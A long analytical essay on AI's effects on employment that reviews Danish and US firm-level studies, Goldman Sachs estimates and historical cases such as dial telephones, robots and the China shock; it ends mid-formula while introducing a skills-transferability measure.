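*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, uses data on which firms adopted AI rather than exposure scores. It combines an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. For firms that first reported using AI in 2023, the study estimated each firm's employment trend from its growth in 2021–22, then measured how far the firm had departed from that trend, compared with firms in the same industry that didn't use AI.

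Employment at firms that adopted AI was about 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment was about 15 percent below trend. Large adopters stayed on trend but moved staff from occupations exposed to AI into others. Across all adopters, employment ended up 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent below in others.

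The cause was again less hiring. The number of staff with less than two years at the firm fell by about a quarter relative to trend, and the workforce grew older. Wages were unaffected.

A firm's employment can be 11 percent below its projected path without the firm having cut any jobs. If a firm was on course to grow by 15 percent and ends up 11 percent below that path, it still has 2 percent more staff than it started with. The path is also uncertain, because it extends growth from 2021–22, when economies were recovering from the pandemic, to the end of 2025. Firms that grew unusually fast in those years would tend to slow down even without AI. Comparing firms within an industry removes a slowdown common to the whole industry, but not one specific to the firms that had grown fastest.

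Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. A manager who wants to save money might buy AI and stop hiring as part of the same plan, and then the firm would have hired less even without AI. About half of adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. If they are right, AI at these firms resembles Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technologies.

Total Danish employment shows almost no effect, because the firms that fell behind employ too few people to change it much. More exposed industries did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption. The rest arose because those industries have more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. The total could still change, because the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, and the study doesn't follow the later adopters. If they take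 as long to fall behind as the earlier ones did, part of their shortfall would not appear until 2027.

Earlier kinds of AI seem to have had the opposite effect on firm size. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify which AI applications US firms built and which tasks those applications could do. To separate AI's effect from the tendency of successful firms to adopt it, they relied on the fact that some firms find AI specialists easier to recruit because the universities they usually hire from began producing more of them.

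They found three effects that largely cancel out:

- A one-standard-deviation rise in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years.
- The same rise in how concentrated the exposure was in a few tasks raised its share by about 7.5 percent, because workers could spend more time on the remaining tasks.
- Firms that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people, including in exposed occupations.

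The first two effects together reduced employment in highly exposed, well-paid jobs by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firms. Once Hampole and colleagues added the growth of firms that adopted AI, the highly exposed jobs' share of all employment rose slightly. Food preparation jobs lost share despite having hardly any exposure, because restaurants rarely adopt AI and grew more slowly. These changes in shares sum to zero across occupations, so they can't show whether total employment rose or fell. Most of the data also predate generative AI, and the firms built the applications themselves, which is quite different from a small Danish firm subscribing to a chatbot.

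Firms can also replace people who were never on the payroll. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens of the expense-management company Ramp tracked businesses that bought freelance work through online marketplaces in early 2022. More than half of them were spending nothing on those marketplaces by the second quarter of 2025. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent about 3 cents more on AI, and a less reliant group spent about 30 cents more. At either rate, payments to AI companies could replace only a small part of the income freelancers lost.

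The fall of more than half is partly due to how Stevens chose the firms. All of them were buying freelance work in 2022, so their spending had a lot of room to fall, and the sample leaves out firms that started buying later. He says that replacing freelancers at individual firms doesn't imply that AI reduces total demand for labour.

### Workers who use AI

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard also studied Denmark, but followed individual workers as well as workplaces. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) links large surveys of chatbot use to official labour records and compares users with non-users before and after adoption. Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. The result was the same for heavy users, early adopters and people early in their careers. Adopters did change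 tasks and switch occupations more.

This seems to conflict with the central bank's finding of a 6 percent shortfall after two years. The conflict may arise partly because people who use a chatbot at work already have a job, so comparing their earnings misses anyone the firm didn't hire. That can't be the whole explanation, because Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect at the workplace level. The central bank's shortfall came only from small firms and widened between two years after adoption and late 2025, so differences in timing and in the mix of firms may explain the rest. Bonin and colleagues could not reproduce their own result with annual accounts from the same firms, which gave a range from about −8 to +5 percent, so less frequent data can evidently miss an effect of this size.

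Even a precise estimate of zero is compatible with many lost jobs. In the United States, about 73 million people, or 45 percent of workers, used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2026. If their hours had fallen by 2 percent, the largest drop consistent with the Danish study, the loss would equal about 1.5 million jobs. This figure applies a Danish limit to American workers, and the best estimate is still zero.

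*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) estimates the effect of AI exposure on employment growth across 686 US occupations from May 2022 to May 2025 at about −0.7 percent, with a 95 percent range of −2.2 to +0.8 percent. The same calculation for 2016–19, before chatbots could have had any effect, gives +1.0 percent, with a range of −1.4 to +3.4. Ordinary differences between occupations are therefore large enough to hide a modest effect of AI.

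### Industries and local areas

Industry employment totals reflect firms opening and closing and workers moving between firms, so they can capture gains that studies of single occupations miss. Makridis and Johnston used official records covering over 95 percent of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They calculated how exposed each industry was to AI in each state from its mix of occupations before the pandemic. Oil companies in Texas and Oklahoma, for example, employ different proportions of programmers, so AI should affect them differently.

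By 2024, industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI had 3.9 percent more employment, about 10 percent more output and a 4.8 percent larger wage bill. Where AI needs a person to work with it, employment rose by about 4 percent. Where AI can work alone, there was no significant effect on employment, and total wages fell slightly. A newer version of the paper, *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026), lowers the output gain to 7 percent and reports the same split in employment.

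Using the first set of figures, workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Wages are about 60 percent of an industry's output, so a 4.8 percent rise in total wages equals 2.9 percent of output, compared with a total gain of 10 percent. Labour's share would then fall from 60 to about 57 percent. Makridis's article on the research, in the online magazine ProMarket, calls this a fall of five percentage points, but it is a fall of about 5 percent, or three percentage points.

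The employment gains occurred in states where workers changed jobs often before the pandemic and were effectively zero in states with low turnover. If AI caused the gains, total employment rises only when workers move to the growing firms.

AI may not have caused these employment gains, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Makridis and Johnston credit earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which writes code, and Jasper, which writes marketing copy. But if fewer than 6 percent of large firms were using AI in production by late 2023, it is hard to see how AI could have raised employment by several percent two years earlier. The exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had also boomed during the pandemic, when office work could continue at home. Iscenko and Curto Millet's timing objection applies as much to these gains as to the losses among young workers.

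Makridis's article also misattributes the study of young workers, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen wrote. It credits Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who wrote a different paper, about AI and productivity.

The results for exposed industries are worse when measured from ChatGPT's launch. A February 2026 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, summarised by thesythesis.ai in *The Net*, found that total US employment had grown by about 2.5 percent since then, while employment had fallen by 1 percent in the most exposed tenth of sectors and by 5 percent in computer systems design. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because employment in exposed industries could have risen strongly from 2021 and slipped after 2022.

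One way to get closer to a total is to look at local employment rates, which reflect people who lost jobs and didn't find others. Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs* describes a study by Alessandra Bonfiglioli and three colleagues that followed US commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, over two decades. Areas that specialised in industries with faster AI adoption lost employment relative to their own trend. In the average area, adoption lowered the employment rate by 0.6 percentage points compared with no adoption, and only high earners avoided the losses.

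Among the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, 0.6 points would be about 1.6 million people. But the estimate comes from differences between areas, so using it for a national total assumes that AI adoption in one area doesn't affect jobs in another. If an insurer in Hartford used AI to cut its prices, its customers in Ohio would have more to spend at local businesses, and comparing the two places would count Ohio's gain as part of Hartford's loss. If the insurer took customers from an Ohio rival instead, the comparison would miss some of the job losses.

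### Goldman Sachs's net estimate

According to Fortune (2026), an April analysis by economists at the bank Goldman Sachs found that AI had removed roughly 25,000 US jobs a month over the past year through substitution and added about 9,000 through augmentation. The net loss of 16,000 a month comes to 192,000 a year, or about 0.12 percent of employment. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* puts the effect on the unemployment rate at 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people, which is close to the annual net loss above.

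The estimate has since fallen. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000 in mid-2026, according to the Miami Herald.

Elsie Peng, who wrote the April analysis, thinks the true effect is probably smaller than 16,000. The estimate doesn't fully count hiring for data-centre construction, or jobs created when higher productivity and incomes raise demand. Economists who expect churn without net loss think new jobs will come mainly from these sources. Because the estimate largely leaves them out, its negative figure can't show that losses exceed gains overall, although it suggests that substitution is larger than augmentation within existing occupations.

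Briggs also expects AI to displace far more people, 9 percent of workers or about 15 million in all. That would take 50 years at 25,000 a month, so his forecast depends on a sharp acceleration. He thinks this is likely because most employers have barely begun to use AI at scale.

### What layoff announcements leave out

The most visible count of jobs lost to AI comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Since mid-2023, employers have blamed AI for about 200,000 announced cuts, or roughly 5,000 a month. By comparison, US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons.

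The reasons companies give for job cuts change a lot. AI was the most common reason in March 2026 but ranked fifth over the first quarter, at about 13 percent of announced cuts, according to The Insider. Many cuts that companies blame on AI also have other causes, such as over-hiring in the pandemic, inflation or pressure from investors. Companies have some reason to blame AI, because it sounds better to shareholders than having hired too many people. Others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a bad reaction. Companies may also carry out only part of the cuts they announce, or make some of them abroad.

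The largest group missing from the count is people whom employers never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the Danish central bank both found that employment fell behind because of weaker hiring, which employers don't announce. For this reason, Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, recommends watching hiring as well as layoffs. Goldman Sachs's estimate of jobs lost to substitution is five times the monthly rate of announced AI cuts, and unfilled posts could explain most of the difference.

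Dixon's survey of workers implies about 25 times as many job losses from AI as employers have announced, though that estimate is probably much too high.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

A count that includes people who were never hired has to compare employment with what it would otherwise have been. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published such an estimate in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The difference of 1.5 million is about 0.9 percent of all US employment.

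According to the report, the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired, and AI may not explain the whole gap, because higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring could also have contributed. Job advertisements provide some evidence that AI played a part. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

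The size of the gap depends on the trend, and so does its sign. The table sets several comparisons side by side.

| Group of jobs | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar jobs | Growth at the 2005–19 pace | −1.5 million |
| White-collar jobs | Their level in April 2023 | −0.7 million |
| All jobs | Their level in April 2023 | +3.7 million |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations, ADP data | Their level in November 2022 | +4 percent |
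| Most exposed fifth of occupations, ADP data | Average growth in the sample | −2 points |
| Engineers, developers, mathematicians and data scientists | Growth in professional jobs since 2022 | +730,000 |

The third row combines a fall of 700,000 white-collar jobs with a gain of 4.4 million jobs in the rest of the economy. The last row is the larger part of The Economist's estimate of 1 million jobs created. A software developer hired in 2024 could therefore hold one of the extra jobs in the last row and also belong to the group that is missing 1.5 million jobs in the first row.

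None of these baselines is obviously the right one. April 2023 came soon after a hiring boom, so comparing with it makes any later slowdown look worse. The 2005–19 period includes a deep recession and a long recovery, and extending its trend to 2026 assumes that the supply of workers would have kept growing as it did then. But the population has aged and the labour force has shrunk by 1 million in the past year, so employment in many occupations would probably be below that trend even without AI.

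A small change in the assumed growth rate can turn an estimated job loss into a gain. Suppose white-collar employment had been 30 million at the end of 2019 and 31.9 million seven years later. If it would have grown by 1.5 percent a year without AI, there are 1.4 million fewer jobs than expected, but if it would have grown by 0.5 percent a year, there are 800,000 more. An economist could reasonably defend either rate after a pandemic, a steep rise in interest rates and a fall in immigration.

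Even if AI accounts for all 1.5 million missing jobs, the decline would be in only one group of occupations. Some of the people who would have held those jobs are among the 4.4 million additional workers elsewhere, and others may be out of work or have left the labour force. The estimate doesn't separate them. Subtracting the 1.5 million from The Economist's estimate of a million jobs created wouldn't give a valid net loss of 500,000, because the two estimates use different baselines and count some of the same occupations.

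## Whether earlier waves of job churn changed employment levels

Job losses from AI are too recent to show whether employment will recover. But economists have followed some earlier waves of job loss for ten or twenty years, and in a few cases they have tracked the workers as well as the jobs. Total employment recovered after some of these waves but not others. Even where it recovered, the new jobs often went to people other than those who had lost the old ones.

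### Telephone operators

In 1920, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1940, AT&T had installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves on more than half of the US network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used census records, company archives and local newspapers to study 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had dial service by 1940.

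A city usually switched to dial telephone service all at once, and the timing could be fairly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. These differences in timing made it possible to compare young women in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not.

After a changeover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. AT&T mostly hired young, white, American-born women, and nearly 2 percent of that group's jobs disappeared immediately. Few operators stayed long, so each position would have employed several women in turn, and the loss may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the age groups that had relied most on operator work.

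Women who reached working age after the changeover were about as likely to have a job as those who reached it before, but they worked in different occupations. The table shows the changeover's effect, in percentage points, on the share of working women in three kinds of job.

| Job | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
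| Restaurant work | +1.20 | +0.44 |

The older group moved mainly into office jobs that paid about as much as telephone work. The younger group moved mainly into restaurants, and the typical pay of the occupations they held fell by about 2 percent.

The finding that overall employment did not fall rests on an imprecise estimate. The share of all young women with a job changed by an estimated +0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43 and a 95 percent range of −0.8 to +0.9. That range includes a fall of 0.66 points, the size of the loss of operator jobs on the same scale, so the estimate alone can't rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The growth of other occupations makes this unlikely. If the operators had simply stopped working, secretaries' share of the remaining workers would have risen by about 0.2 points and restaurant workers' by less than 0.1, but both rose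 by much more.

Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them to the next census, using family trees to follow those who changed their names when they married. Operators over 25 in cities that changed over were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working a decade later than operators elsewhere. That accounts for more than half of the operator jobs this age group lost. Among women of all ages who kept working, about one in ten ended up in a lower-paying occupation because of the changeover. In a 1933 government survey, 78 displaced operators in two cities reported what they were doing a year later. The telephone company had rehired 18, other industries had hired 33, and about a third had found neither kind of work.

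The switch to dial telephones doesn't fit the usual explanation for new jobs, which is that cheaper production raises demand. Telephone charges typically went up after a changeover, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Dial switching was therefore close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology. The telephone industry also didn't hire more young women for other work.

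Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor's practice, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes. Some of these employers may have wanted such staff for years but been unable to compete with the telephone company for them. The evidence for this is indirect and covers only secretarial work. Restaurants absorbed more young women than offices did, but the researchers found no sign of new uses for labour there.

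The recovery also depended on the local economy. In cities hit hardest at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after a changeover, and it fell more where the slump was worse. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also did worse.

### Computing and the turnover of firms

Computers spread over decades, and their effect is harder to isolate. Esposito and Zhang used Census Bureau data to sort US firms by when they first had employees. The table gives payroll jobs in millions.

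| Firms that first had employees | 1978 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1978 | 67.8 | 62.1 | −5.7 |
| In 1978 or later | 2.6 | 45.7 | +43.1 |
| All firms | 70.3 | 107.7 | +37.4 |

Older firms lost about 8 percent of their jobs in twenty years, while newer firms came to hold 42.4 percent of all jobs. Five years after starting, a typical group of new firms employed about 80 percent as many people as at the beginning, even after accounting for closures.

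The employment level rose too. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, the employment-to-population ratio went from about 59 percent in 1978 to 64 percent in 1998, mainly because more women took jobs. The computing era therefore combined heavy churn with rising employment, but computers may have contributed little to either. New firms keep forming, while the group of older firms gains no members, so newer firms would gain a large share of jobs over any twenty years, whatever the technology.

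To measure the effect of technology more directly, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries by how exposed their occupations were to automation patents. The next table shows how employment differed in industries one standard deviation more exposed, as a percentage of each industry's total employment in 1978, with standard errors in brackets.

| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms from before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
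| Firms from 1977 or later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |
| Total | −4.13 | −3.45 |

The early loss at older firms is clearly different from zero, but neither estimate for 1998 is, so there is no firm evidence that new firms in exposed industries later made up for it. Taken at face value, the 1998 estimates mean that new firms replaced a little under two-thirds of the shortfall. That shortfall is relative to other industries. Employment in the average industry grew by 53 percent over the period, so an industry one standard deviation more exposed would still have grown by about 50 percent.

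Even the early loss may not be due to automation. It appeared during the deep recession of the early 1980s, and the patents used to measure exposure date from 1980 to 1989, so many came after the jobs were lost. The data also track firms instead of people, so they would look the same whether a typist who lost her job at an old insurance company joined a new software firm or stopped working.

### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

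Industrial robots are machines that work without an operator and that firms can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding or packing. In the United States, their number grew by about one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. The car industry had 38 percent of them.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated the effect of robots on US commuting zones. They calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries before robots arrived and the later spread of robots in each industry. To avoid confusing the effect of robots with other problems in US industries, they relied on how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe. They also checked that more exposed areas had not already been following different trends between 1970 and 1990.

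The rise in robots lowered the employment-to-population ratio in the average area by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six jobs in the area. Some of these jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, because people who lost factory jobs or took pay cuts spent less locally.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points. Brown, summarising the study for the MIT Sloan School of Management, gives the total as about 400,000 jobs. Even if all of them had disappeared between 1993 and 2007, that would be under 30,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the roughly 30 million jobs that US employers destroy each year. But the losses were clustered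 in a few places, such as Detroit, which Acemoglu cites in Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*.

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States but no measurable loss of total employment. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced factory employment by only about half as much as in the United States, and new service jobs fully offset the loss. Most of the new jobs were in local firms that serve other businesses.

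Their main estimate equals a gain of 0.7 jobs per robot, with a 95 percent range from roughly 2.8 jobs lost to 4.2 gained. This range excludes a local loss as large as the American one, so the effect probably does differ between the countries.

In Germany, robots mostly affected people who had not yet started work. Factories kept their existing workers, often in new and better-paid roles in the same plant, and hired fewer young people. Those young people found work in services, and more of them went to university instead of doing vocational training. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings and did not easily recover. With telephone operators, by contrast, existing workers were hurt most. The German pattern is closer to the early one for AI, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found less hiring of young people into exposed jobs and no comparable decline among experienced workers.

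Labour institutions may explain part of the difference from the United States. Dauth and colleagues found that German job losses from robots were largest in areas where unions were weak. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation helps more where workers are scarce and expensive, which could also explain part of the difference. The two explanations are hard to separate because strong unions also raise wages.

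The German data also show that the choice of employment measure matters, because a country can gain jobs while the amount of paid work falls. Over the twenty years, full-time-equivalent employment, which counts a part-time job as half, fell by about 1 percent in the average district. The number of jobs, counting each part-time job as one, rose. Robots do not explain either change.

### Imports from China

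Import competition can remove jobs much as machines do, and the growth of Chinese exports after 1990 is the best-documented recent case of concentrated job loss in the United States. The losses were concentrated in towns that made furniture, textiles, toys and electronics. The growth in import competition levelled off around 2010, so economists could study the following decade.

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that Chinese import competition was still depressing local employment in 2019. They estimate that it lowered the share of adults in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points and the overall employment rate by about 1.3 points, or 86 percent as much, so other local employers had absorbed few of the losses. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and people aged 25 to 39. The effects were worse in places that had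 fewer graduates and depended on a narrow range of industries.

In *Places versus People* (2025), the same three economists and two co-authors used individual employment records to separate the recovery of places from the recovery of people. They found that the number of jobs in the affected areas had more than recovered after 2010, but the employment-to-population ratio was still depressed. This can happen if the adult population grows faster than the number of jobs.

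The new jobs went mostly to people who had been too young to work when the factories cut staff, and to immigrants taking their first job in the country. Many were women or graduates, and much of the work was in health care, education, shops and hospitality, often at fairly low pay. Former factory workers contributed very little to the recovery. Most stayed in the area and in the labour force, but they never fully regained their earnings.

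These places appear to have recovered by 2019 if we look only at job numbers, and the telephone study gives a similar impression if we look only at young women. Employment can recover over a generation because new people replace those who lost out, which is a recovery for the economy but doesn't help the original workers.

### Jobs lost in recessions

Many automated jobs seem to have disappeared during recessions. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied US employment in *routine occupations*, which follow set procedures, such as assembly work and bookkeeping. Since the mid-1980s, essentially all the job losses in these occupations have come during downturns. Routine jobs came back after earlier recessions but not after those that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, when total employment recovered slowly even as output grew again. Jaimovich and Siu calculate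 that these "jobless recoveries" would not have happened if routine jobs had returned as they used to.

Their data are national, so they don't have to infer a total from differences between places, but they can't show what caused the losses. Computers and robots are likely causes, but imports from China eliminated many of the same factory jobs during and after the 2001 recession. The timing fits Chodorow-Reich and Wieland's finding that moving work between industries raises unemployment mainly in recessions. AI's job losses could follow the same pattern.

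Danny Yagan's *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (2019), which Chandar cites as a reason to worry about sudden shocks, uses tax records to follow people according to where they lived in 2007. For each extra percentage point rise in local unemployment between 2007 and 2009, people from that area were more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to be working in 2015. Local unemployment rates had mostly evened out by then, so the lasting damage was to people who no longer counted as unemployed. Older and lower-paid workers fared worst.

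Yagan estimates that this effect explains more than half of the fall in the US employment rate between 2007 and 2015, after adjusting for age. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who had jobs dropped from about 80 percent in early 2007 to about 75 percent at the end of 2009, and did not return to 80 percent until 2019, after ten years of growth.

### From local estimates to a national total

The studies of telephone operators, robots, Chinese imports and the Great Recession all compare places, so they estimate relative effects, not the change in national employment. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting to Robots*, note that estimating the effect on the whole economy requires a model.

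The US robot study's local estimate of six jobs lost per robot leaves out the jobs that cheaper goods and higher profits create in other areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate these gains with a model of trade between areas, and including them reduces the estimated loss to 3.3 jobs per robot. This second estimate depends on assumptions about how people respond to lower prices, so it is less certain than the local one.

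National effects can also deepen job losses. If people in car towns buy fewer appliances, factories elsewhere lose orders, and the comparison understates the total loss because the "unaffected" places have lost jobs too. Government policy can either add to the losses or offset them. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so if it cuts the rate in response to job losses, the extra jobs appear everywhere and comparing places will not detect them. In a recession like that of 2007–09, when the Fed could not cut much further, rate cuts added fewer jobs for the comparison to miss.

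For telephone operators, the direction of any error is unclear. Some older operators moved away after a changeover, and if they took jobs that women in other cities would have had, some of the harm fell outside the cities that changed over. But the gains to AT&T's shareholders were also spread across the country. Both effects were probably small, because operators were a small share of all workers.

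Comparing places can isolate the effect of a technology, but economists then need a model to estimate the national effect. National figures, such as those for routine jobs or for new firms in the computing era, include every gain and loss, but economists can't tell from them how much of the change is due to technology. None of the evidence from earlier episodes both isolates the effect of technology and measures it nationally, so these studies can't establish whether technology has ever reduced total employment.

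### Speed, concentration and the state of the economy

The table compares the episodes on three features that might explain why employment recovered in some and not in others.

| Episode | How quickly jobs disappeared | Where the losses fell | Wider economy | Employment rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | At once in each city, over 20 years nationally | Spread over many cities | Boom, then Depression | Unchanged for young women, except in cities that were worst hit or relied on manufacturing |
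| Computing | Over decades | Most industries | Mostly growing after 1982 | Higher nationally |
| Robots, United States | Over about 15 years | Areas with car plants and similar factories | Mostly growing | Lower in exposed areas |
| Robots, Germany | Over 20 years | Areas with car plants | Weak, then growing | Unchanged |
| Imports from China | Over about 10 to 20 years | Factory towns | Recessions in 2001 and 2007–09 | Still lower in exposed areas in 2019 |
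| Great Recession | Within two years | Everywhere, but unevenly | Severe recession | Still lower in hard-hit areas in 2015 |

The harm from job losses seems to depend on how fast the jobs disappear compared with how often workers in the occupation normally leave. Telephone operators had the quickest local job losses, yet young women's employment did not change, while the slower loss of factory jobs to China did lasting harm. Operators were mostly young and rarely stayed long, so the losses mainly affected women who had not yet been hired, and they had time to choose something else. Older operators, who would probably have stayed, did badly. German factories slowed the adjustment by keeping their workers and hiring fewer new ones, even though robots arrived faster there than in the United States.

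Geographic concentration matters more clearly. Towns that relied on a few factories lost local spending along with the factory jobs, and had few other employers to absorb laid-off workers. Operator jobs were a small part of every city's economy, so a city that lost them still had offices, shops and restaurants. But concentration does not guarantee a lasting loss. Germany's robots were at least as concentrated as America's, in places such as Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen and Audi have plants, and they did no measurable harm to total employment there. Unlike a plant that closes because of imports, a successful car plant can support a town with fewer people on the assembly line if it buys more services from nearby firms.

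Of these features, the state of the economy is the most consistently linked to employment losses. In the telephone study, young women's employment fell after a changeover in the cities with the worst slump, and routine jobs disappeared during recessions. The telephone result is especially useful because the machines and the occupation were the same in every city. But with only six episodes, which also differ in other ways, including workers' age, unions and whether the cause was a machine or a trade partner, we can't tell how much each feature contributes.

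AI looks fairly favourable on some of these features. Exposed office jobs are spread across the country, and the losses so far have come mostly through reduced hiring. US unemployment is also low, so people who miss out on one job have a reasonable chance of finding another, although a recession could change this quickly.

The precedent of dial switching is less reassuring on scale, because AI could eliminate a larger share of young workers' jobs. Dial switching removed about 2 percent of young women's jobs in each city. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used, the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI employed 57 percent of all workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022. Only a fraction of those jobs may go, but if even one in ten did, that age group would lose nearly three times the share of jobs that young women lost to dial switching.

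The earlier technologies were also narrow, so the machine that replaced operators did not threaten the jobs that would-be operators took instead. Office work was one of the main fields people moved into after earlier waves of automation, and it is the work AI does best. These episodes are therefore a better guide to what happens when a technology removes one kind of job than to what happens when it threatens several at once.

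## Whether displaced workers can move into the new jobs

Suppose AI removes a secretary's job while a new data centre gives an electrical contractor enough work to hire one more electrician. Total employment stays level only if the contractor fills the post without leaving another job empty. A warehouse worker could train for the electrical job and the secretary could take the warehouse job, so the secretary doesn't have to become an electrician. But each move takes time, and the secretary may end up with lower pay or stop looking before anything suitable comes up.

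Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers and argues that a 5 percent faster pace of job creation would reabsorb them all, according to the Miami Herald. US employers create about 30 million jobs a year, so 5 percent more would be 1.5 million a year, or 15 million in ten years. This calculation doesn't show whether the displaced workers could get those jobs or the ones vacated by people who take them.

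### The lost jobs and the new ones

Clerical and customer-service jobs have little in common with the jobs AI is adding in the trades and engineering. The table gives rounded US figures for 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation | Median yearly pay | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | $43,000 | High-school diploma, short training |
| General office clerk | $44,000 | High-school diploma, short training |
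| Electrician | $62,000 | High-school diploma, apprenticeship of four or five years |
| Electrical engineer | $112,000 | Degree |
| Software developer | $133,000 | Degree |

A clerk who becomes an electrician eventually earns about 40 percent more, but has to live on a trainee's pay first. That is a good investment at 25, but at 58 the apprenticeship could take up most of the time left before retirement. Software jobs usually require a degree, and software is one of the fields where young people already find it harder to get a first job. Data annotation is easier to enter, but much of it is hourly contract work.

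The jobs at risk and the new jobs also differ by sex. About 6.1 million US workers, mostly clerical, have jobs that are highly exposed to AI and would probably struggle to adapt if they lost them. About 86 percent of these workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Fewer than one in twenty electricians are women.

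Location is less of an obstacle for these workers than it was for workers in factory towns, but it still matters. In nine out of ten US metropolitan and smaller urban areas, between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers are in this vulnerable group. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks. San Jose and Seattle, which have much of the AI industry, have below-average shares. So clerical losses would probably be spread across many areas, while many of the new technical jobs would be elsewhere.

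There are also far fewer new data-centre jobs than clerical jobs. The United States has about 4.2 million general office clerks and secretaries, not counting legal, medical and executive secretaries. The Economist counted 320,000 extra jobs in the industries that build and equip data centres, and the centres themselves have perhaps 100,000 permanent hands-on jobs. Together these equal about a tenth of the clerical total. If AI removed a large share of clerical jobs, most of the people who held them would have to find work unrelated to AI.

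### Which exposed workers could adapt

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering 96 percent of the US workforce, on adaptive capacity, their term for the ability to change jobs after a layoff without great loss. The score averages four measures with equal weight: workers' savings net of unsecured debt, how well their skills transfer, how dense their local labour markets are, and the share aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

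The skills measure is

T = Σ nⱼ sⱼ (1 + gⱼ) / Σ nⱼ (1 + gⱼ)

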